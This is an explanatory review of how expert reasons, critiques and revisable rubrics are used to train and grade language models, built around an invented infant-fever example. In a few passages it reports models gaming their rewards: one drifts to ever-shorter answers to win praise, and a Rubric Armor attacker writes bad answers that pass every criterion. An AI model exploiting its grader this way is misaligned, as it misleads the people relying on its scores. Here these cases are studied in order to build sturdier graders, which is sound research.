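An ordinary test with the same colours would have shown almost no difference. Without reasons, the model that used camera images chose the wrong cube 83% of the time after the colour swap, because it had learned to look for red. The simpler method barely helped, so collecting reasons achieves little unless training makes the model rely on them. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the model without camera images was still 78% accurate after the swap. But a program produced all the reasons, and they were always true.

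In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared 350 pairs of paths by a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. Nayak and colleagues also tried regularisation, which needs no reasons and penalises rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next. Three annotators then judged the resulting paths without knowing which method had produced them. The columns show how often they preferred each method's paths when the learned reward had a low or high weight in the robot's training.

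| Reward model trained with | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 33% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped much more than preferences alone, but regularisation did at least as well, and in the annotators' judgement, combining the two brought no further gain. The reasons may have worked mainly by keeping the reward model from fitting chance patterns in a small data set, which regularisation can also do with less effort. Still, the annotators gave their reasons by ticking items on a short list, and a tick next to "safe clearance" conveys less than the paediatrician's sentence. The robot also faced familiar kinds of obstacles, so the experiment didn't test the main advantage of reasons, that they cover new cases.

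### When words do no better than numbers

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the fairest comparisons between comments and scores, because both came from the same grader. GPT-5-nano gave each answer a casual comment, a professional comment and a score. The researchers trained one model on the scores with GRPO. They trained another to write the kind of answer that would receive a given comment, and at test time they asked it for an answer that would receive praise.

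Comments successfully replaced scores in training but brought no real improvement. The model trained on comments averaged 38.7% on five mathematics tests, and the model trained on scores averaged 38.4%. On three tests of general reasoning, the best results were 47.8% with comments and 47.5% with scores.

This may be because the comments were vague. A typical negative comment called the answer badly structured and its content unusable, which adds little to a low score. It didn't identify a wrong step or a broken rule. In Xu and colleagues' terms, such a comment is closer to a reward than to a correction. More specific comments might have helped more, and so might comments on tasks without a single right answer, where a score explains less.

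The same experiment shows that the quality of the comments matters. In a smaller-scale version of the training, accuracy on mathematics fell from 35.3% to 32.8% when the researchers used only casual comments in the style of ordinary users. The untrained model scored 27.0%, so even these comments helped. Training a model to write the critiques reduced its score to 9.1%. Song and colleagues succeeded with a similar idea, but they used detailed critiques and continued to reward correct answers.

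### When the stated reason is wrong

People don't always know why they made a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. Experts may also be unaware of what sways them, such as a memo's length. Such errors are systematic, so they break the assumption that feedback is unbiased.

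A wrong reason can also do more damage than a wrong score. If the paediatrician accidentally gives one good reply 3 out of 10, other scores will largely offset the mistake. Conflicting reasons can't be averaged like scores. If she writes that a feverish baby needs a doctor only if the baby seems ill, the mistake applies to every feverish baby who seems well, including the ten-week-old.

The methods that make the best use of reasons are also the most vulnerable to bad ones. If an annotator told Hwang and colleagues' robot that the red cube was better because it was red, the training would tie the reward to colour and suppress the evidence about size. HELiX tolerates some inconsistency, so one bad comment won't necessarily eliminate the true hypothesis, but a consistent bias can, and HELiX never brings back a hypothesis it has dropped.

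Luo and colleagues saw something similar happen with matters of taste. Their model learned to produce answers that earned praise, including praise for being concise. It wrote shorter answers, received more such praise and shortened them further, until training became unstable and the researchers had to remove comments about length. The reasons given in the feedback were not false, but the model had applied a minor remark about style to every answer.

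None of these experiments planted false reasons to measure how far they spread. Most of them also used feedback from language models or programs, which is cheap, consistent and usually in the format the researchers want. The human comments came from paid annotators and the contributors to HelpSteer3, and the reasons in the robot experiment were ticked on a list. No experiment compared scores with reasons written by doctors or lawyers about work in their own field.

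Even a sound explanation may not help a model. In 2021 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found that explanations helped a classifier on an artificial task they designed, but not on three existing language data sets. Their classifier was far smaller than current models, which follow explanations much better. But the robot experiment shows that a model can still fail to learn from a true and relevant reason if the training method is poor.

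A developer can catch some bad reasons before training on them by asking a model what each one implies for nearby cases. For the fever correction, the model would predict that a ten-week-old who seems well must see a doctor today, and that a two-year-old who seems well doesn't need to for the fever alone. If the paediatrician disagrees with either prediction, the reason needs rewording. Checking them takes her a few seconds, and it tests how the reason applies beyond the original case, which a score can't supply.

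## Revising the standard as new outputs and corrections arrive

Once the paediatrician has checked a reason against similar cases, it can go into the rubric and apply to later replies. Teams keep revising rubrics this way long after the first draft, partly because experts find new faults and partly because they change their minds about what an old criterion meant.

### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence. The developers chose criteria, many of which GPT-4 had suggested, and graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Software then selected the version of each check that best matched their grades.

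While grading, five of the nine developers saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected and wanted to add criteria for them. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those whose entries were mostly proper nouns.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Developers who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria still refined their criteria later. The researchers doubt that more time would settle them, because the criteria depended on what the model happened to write. They compare this to the law, where new cases keep testing the existing rules.

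A session of at most 40 minutes can't show whether criteria would eventually settle. The developers also had no professional training or published guidance for this task. A paediatrician, by contrast, knows before reading any replies that a feverish six-week-old needs a doctor, but she is much less likely to foresee a near miss such as "seek prompt medical advice". Experts can therefore write the critical criteria in advance, but they need to see outputs to find the borderline cases.

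Drift can also lower a standard. The two developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. A paediatrician who reads fifty replies that mention the doctor only in the last paragraph could get used to that too. Asking her to justify each change helps. If her only reason for dropping the rule about putting the doctor first is that "they all do it", the rule should stay, because parents may stop reading before the last paragraph.

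Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea in their own fields. The researchers did this in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and weren't told that the human-written idea was the same both times. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings were much less stable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 between rounds. One person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to clearly show a change of opinion. The weight researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed about the same.

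The researchers, unlike the developers, kept their priorities, but they applied them inconsistently, so averaging several ratings would probably help more than rewriting the criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned a machine grader to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. Its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for how each person's rating changed on the one idea they rated in both rounds. But a correction based on one idea per person is noisy, so the improvement may have been real but too small to detect.

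Experts may also tire of revising. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The teaching experts helped write the evaluation criteria, but they found repetitive tasks tiring and struggled to design criteria because they knew little about AI.

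### The revision loop

A team can ask less of its experts by collecting their corrections and turning them into criteria itself. Here is an invented example for the fever rubric:

| Step | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Collect corrections | Gathers 12 corrected replies, each with a reason |
| Group the reasons | Finds that 7 concern replies that let the parent wait for an evening appointment |
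| Amend or add a criterion | Changes criterion A from "have a doctor see the baby today" to "call 111 or the GP surgery now" |
| Regrade old outputs | Applies the new wording to every stored reply |
| Check for conflicts | Finds that a reply calling an ambulance for a baby who is struggling to breathe now fails, and adds that alternative |
| Record the version | Saves version 2 with the date, the reason and the guidance it follows |

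Without the fifth step, the new wording would have penalised the safest reply in the set. The team noticed the problem only because it had kept old replies and their expert-approved verdicts.

A language model can do some of the revising. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) uses a model to match experts' free-form comments to the sections of an existing rubric. The model keeps each criterion or strengthens its wording, and adds a new one only where a comment raises a point the rubric doesn't cover. As a result, the rubric grows more slowly and fewer criteria overlap.

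Letting a model elaborate the wording freely is riskier. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between people and machine graders fell by 15–20% when a model expanded human-written criteria with qualifiers and examples, but that short, relevant examples in the criteria improved agreement. The model's additions probably changed the meaning or emphasis, so an expert should approve the final wording even if a model drafts it.

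A team also has to decide when to stop revising. For *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, researchers prompted the machine grader to explain its scores and reworded the criteria it had misapplied. They stopped when its scores no longer moved closer to their own. The final correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96 for factual criteria and 0.78 for criteria about how the reply delivered its advice. A team can use this rule to tell when more rewording is unlikely to improve agreement, but not to find a missing criterion.

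### Ripple-down rules

Pathologists in Sydney were revising a standard in this way more than thirty years ago. From 1984, the Garvan ES1 system added clinical comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners. Its rules were hard to maintain because a change that fixed one report could spoil another. According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who worked on the problem, noticed that experts explaining their corrections justified their judgements in ways that depended on the context in which someone asked. The experts never described how they had reached those judgements.

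Compton and Jansen therefore stopped asking experts for general rules. In their method, ripple-down rules, when the system gets a case wrong, the expert supplies the right conclusion and picks a feature that distinguishes this case from the one behind the faulty rule. The system adds an exception that applies only where the faulty rule does. It also stores the new case, called a cornerstone case, to check later changes against. Compton and Jansen call these cases the most important resource for maintaining the knowledge (1990, quoted in Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*).

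Suppose the system starts with rule 1, based on the six-week-old, and an expert then corrects it twice:

| Rule | When the system tests it | Condition | Conclusion | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | Fever, under three months | Doctor today | Six-week-old with a fever |
| 2 | If rule 1 applies | Vaccinated in the last 48 hours | Follow the post-vaccination advice | Nine-week-old vaccinated yesterday |
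| 3 | If rule 1 applies and rule 2 doesn't | Struggling to breathe | Ambulance | Five-week-old struggling to breathe |

The first exception comes from the Glasgow health board's guidance. Rule 1 gives "doctor today" for the nine-week-old, and the expert disagrees. She can't choose "has a fever" as the distinguishing feature, because the six-week-old had one too. The system accepts "vaccinated in the last 48 hours" because it is true of the nine-week-old but not the six-week-old. The six-week-old still gets "doctor today". The five-week-old then leads to the second exception in the same way.

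The check covers only stored cases. If the expert had chosen "over eight weeks old" for rule 2, the system would have accepted that too, and an unvaccinated ten-week-old would have received the wrong advice. Even with the right feature, a baby who was vaccinated yesterday and is struggling to breathe gets the post-vaccination advice, because the system stops at rule 2. Fixing this would take another correction. Preston, Compton and colleagues therefore describe the check as less than total validation in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*.

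Their later version tests all the exceptions to a rule and can return several conclusions, so this baby would get both the vaccination advice and the ambulance. But a new rule may affect many stored cases, so the expert has to add conditions until the rule no longer changes any conclusion that should stand. In practice, two or three cases were usually enough to make the rule precise.

*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes how widely the method spread. PEIRS, a system at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, ran from 1991 to 1995 and grew to about 2,000 rules, all built by a trainee pathologist. It added comments to about 100 of the laboratory's 500 daily reports and ended only because a new hospital computer system couldn't connect to it. Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company founded by members of the same group, later had more than 800 sets of rules in use, the largest with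 about 16,000 rules.

By the company's figure, pathologists typically needed a minute or two to add a rule. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, taking about 28 hours in the first year and 10 or fewer in each later year. That total of at most 98 hours works out to about two minutes per rule, consistent with the company's figure. Compton holds a small stake in the company. These numbers measure effort and use, not whether the comments helped patients.

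Correcting a chatbot would take longer. A laboratory report contains named measurements, so the pathologist can select a feature from a menu, but whether a reply "puts the doctor first" is a judgement about text, and a machine grader can get it wrong. A rubric can still use the method's stored cases and its exceptions that apply only in a stated situation.

### Adding criteria during training

A model in training changes faster than experts can correct it, so some developers use another model to add criteria. (Ye and Benton's updated graders serve the same purpose without a written list.) *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a human-written rubric for each question. At every training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric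 doesn't cover into new weighted criteria and removes duplicates. The reward then includes about eight new criteria per question as well as the original ones.

The formal argument concerns the criteria that a rubric lacks. Let $g_U$ be the training update that the complete set of criteria would produce, $g_R$ the update from the rubric as written, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

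$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The square root measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in its parameters $\theta$. When more weight is missing, training can go further in the wrong direction. Adding a criterion tightens this limit only if the criterion belongs to the complete set, so the result does not protect against adding bad criteria.

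Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on expert science and mathematics questions in some runs and on general questions in others. The first two columns of results come from the expert runs and the last two from the general runs.

| Criteria used in training | Expert rubrics | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.6 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
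| Human-written | 39.2 | 36.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus a fixed general list | 39.7 | 36.6 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 40.9 | 33.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus comparisons with the initial model | 41.4 | 37.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 41.5 | 38.1 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The new criteria raised scores on every test, including the expert rubrics, which contained only human-written criteria. But most of the large gain on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, was associated with longer answers. After adjustment for length, the human-written rubrics brought no gain, and the new criteria brought two or three points.

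o3-mini is instructed to base every criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge. This keeps it from inventing requirements. But if neither answer advises taking the baby to a doctor, comparing them won't reveal the omission, so an expert still has to supply that criterion.

### Repairing a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a rubric's weaknesses before training starts. One model tries to write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. If a grader gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision counts only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The repair model also receives earlier attacks and fixes, much as the pathologists' system kept its cornerstone cases. The process runs for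 up to seven rounds.

A successful attack on the original fever rubric might explain everything well but tell the parent at 9 a.m. to take the baby to a 6 p.m. appointment. This answer meets all five criteria, but the wait is too long. The fix would be the same change to criterion A as in the revision loop, but made before any parent received the bad advice.

The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs for which the better answer was known. Accuracy was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing the bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%. The rubrics grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one group of tests, so the gain came from better criteria, not a longer list. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of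 15 comparisons across three small models, though some margins were tiny.

No experts took part, and in the main experiment one model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, judged quality and made the repairs. If the model lacks the information that a nine-hour wait is dangerous at six weeks, it will neither write that attack nor recognise the defect. The method also ignores any answer that fails a criterion. Answer 1 fails criterion A and still outscores Answer 2, but it would never count as an attack, so the method can't detect that criterion A has too few points.

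Yang and colleagues didn't compare their method with online elicitation. A developer could use both, because their method fixes loopholes in advance that a model can predict, while online elicitation responds to what the trained model actually does.

### What revision costs

Every revision makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. If version 2 of the fever rubric raises criterion A from 5 points to 8, Answer 1 drops from 0.62 to 0.50 even though its text is the same. A developer who compared last month's score with this month's would think the model had got worse. A team can avoid this by storing the outputs and regrading them under the new version. At ProfBench's rate of about 0.02 cents per verdict, regrading 10,000 replies on five criteria would cost about $10. Expert verdicts cost much more to repeat, so a team might have experts regrade only a fixed sample.

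The grader's model and prompt also affect the score, so the record should include them. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes software for grading with rubrics, is a good example. It documents version 1.5.3 but states that its main experiments ran on version 0.3.2, and it doesn't attribute the earlier results to later prompt changes.

Revision can also fit a rubric too closely to one model, as happened with Meta's second set of rubrics. A team can guard against this by testing each new criterion on outputs from a different model. Adding criteria reduces the relative weight of the old ones. If online elicitation added eight criteria worth 2 points each to the fever rubric, criterion A's share of the points would fall from 38% to 17%.

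A change in professional guidance is harder to handle, because verdicts that were right become wrong. Suppose NICE lowered its age threshold for urgent assessment from three months to two. Verdicts on replies about six-week-olds would stand, but those about ten-week-olds would need review. A team that had recorded the source of each criterion could quickly find the ones to review. If experts had recorded only preferences, without reasons, they would have to compare every affected pair again. A model trained on the old verdicts would keep giving the old advice until someone retrained it or changed its instructions.

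Under ripple-down rules, stored cases can even block a revision, because the system protects past conclusions. For example, a stored case of a ten-week-old with the conclusion "doctor today" would block the new rule. The tool that Preston and colleagues describe lets the expert assign the new conclusion to the stored case instead, but she has to recognise that the old conclusion, once correct, is now out of date.
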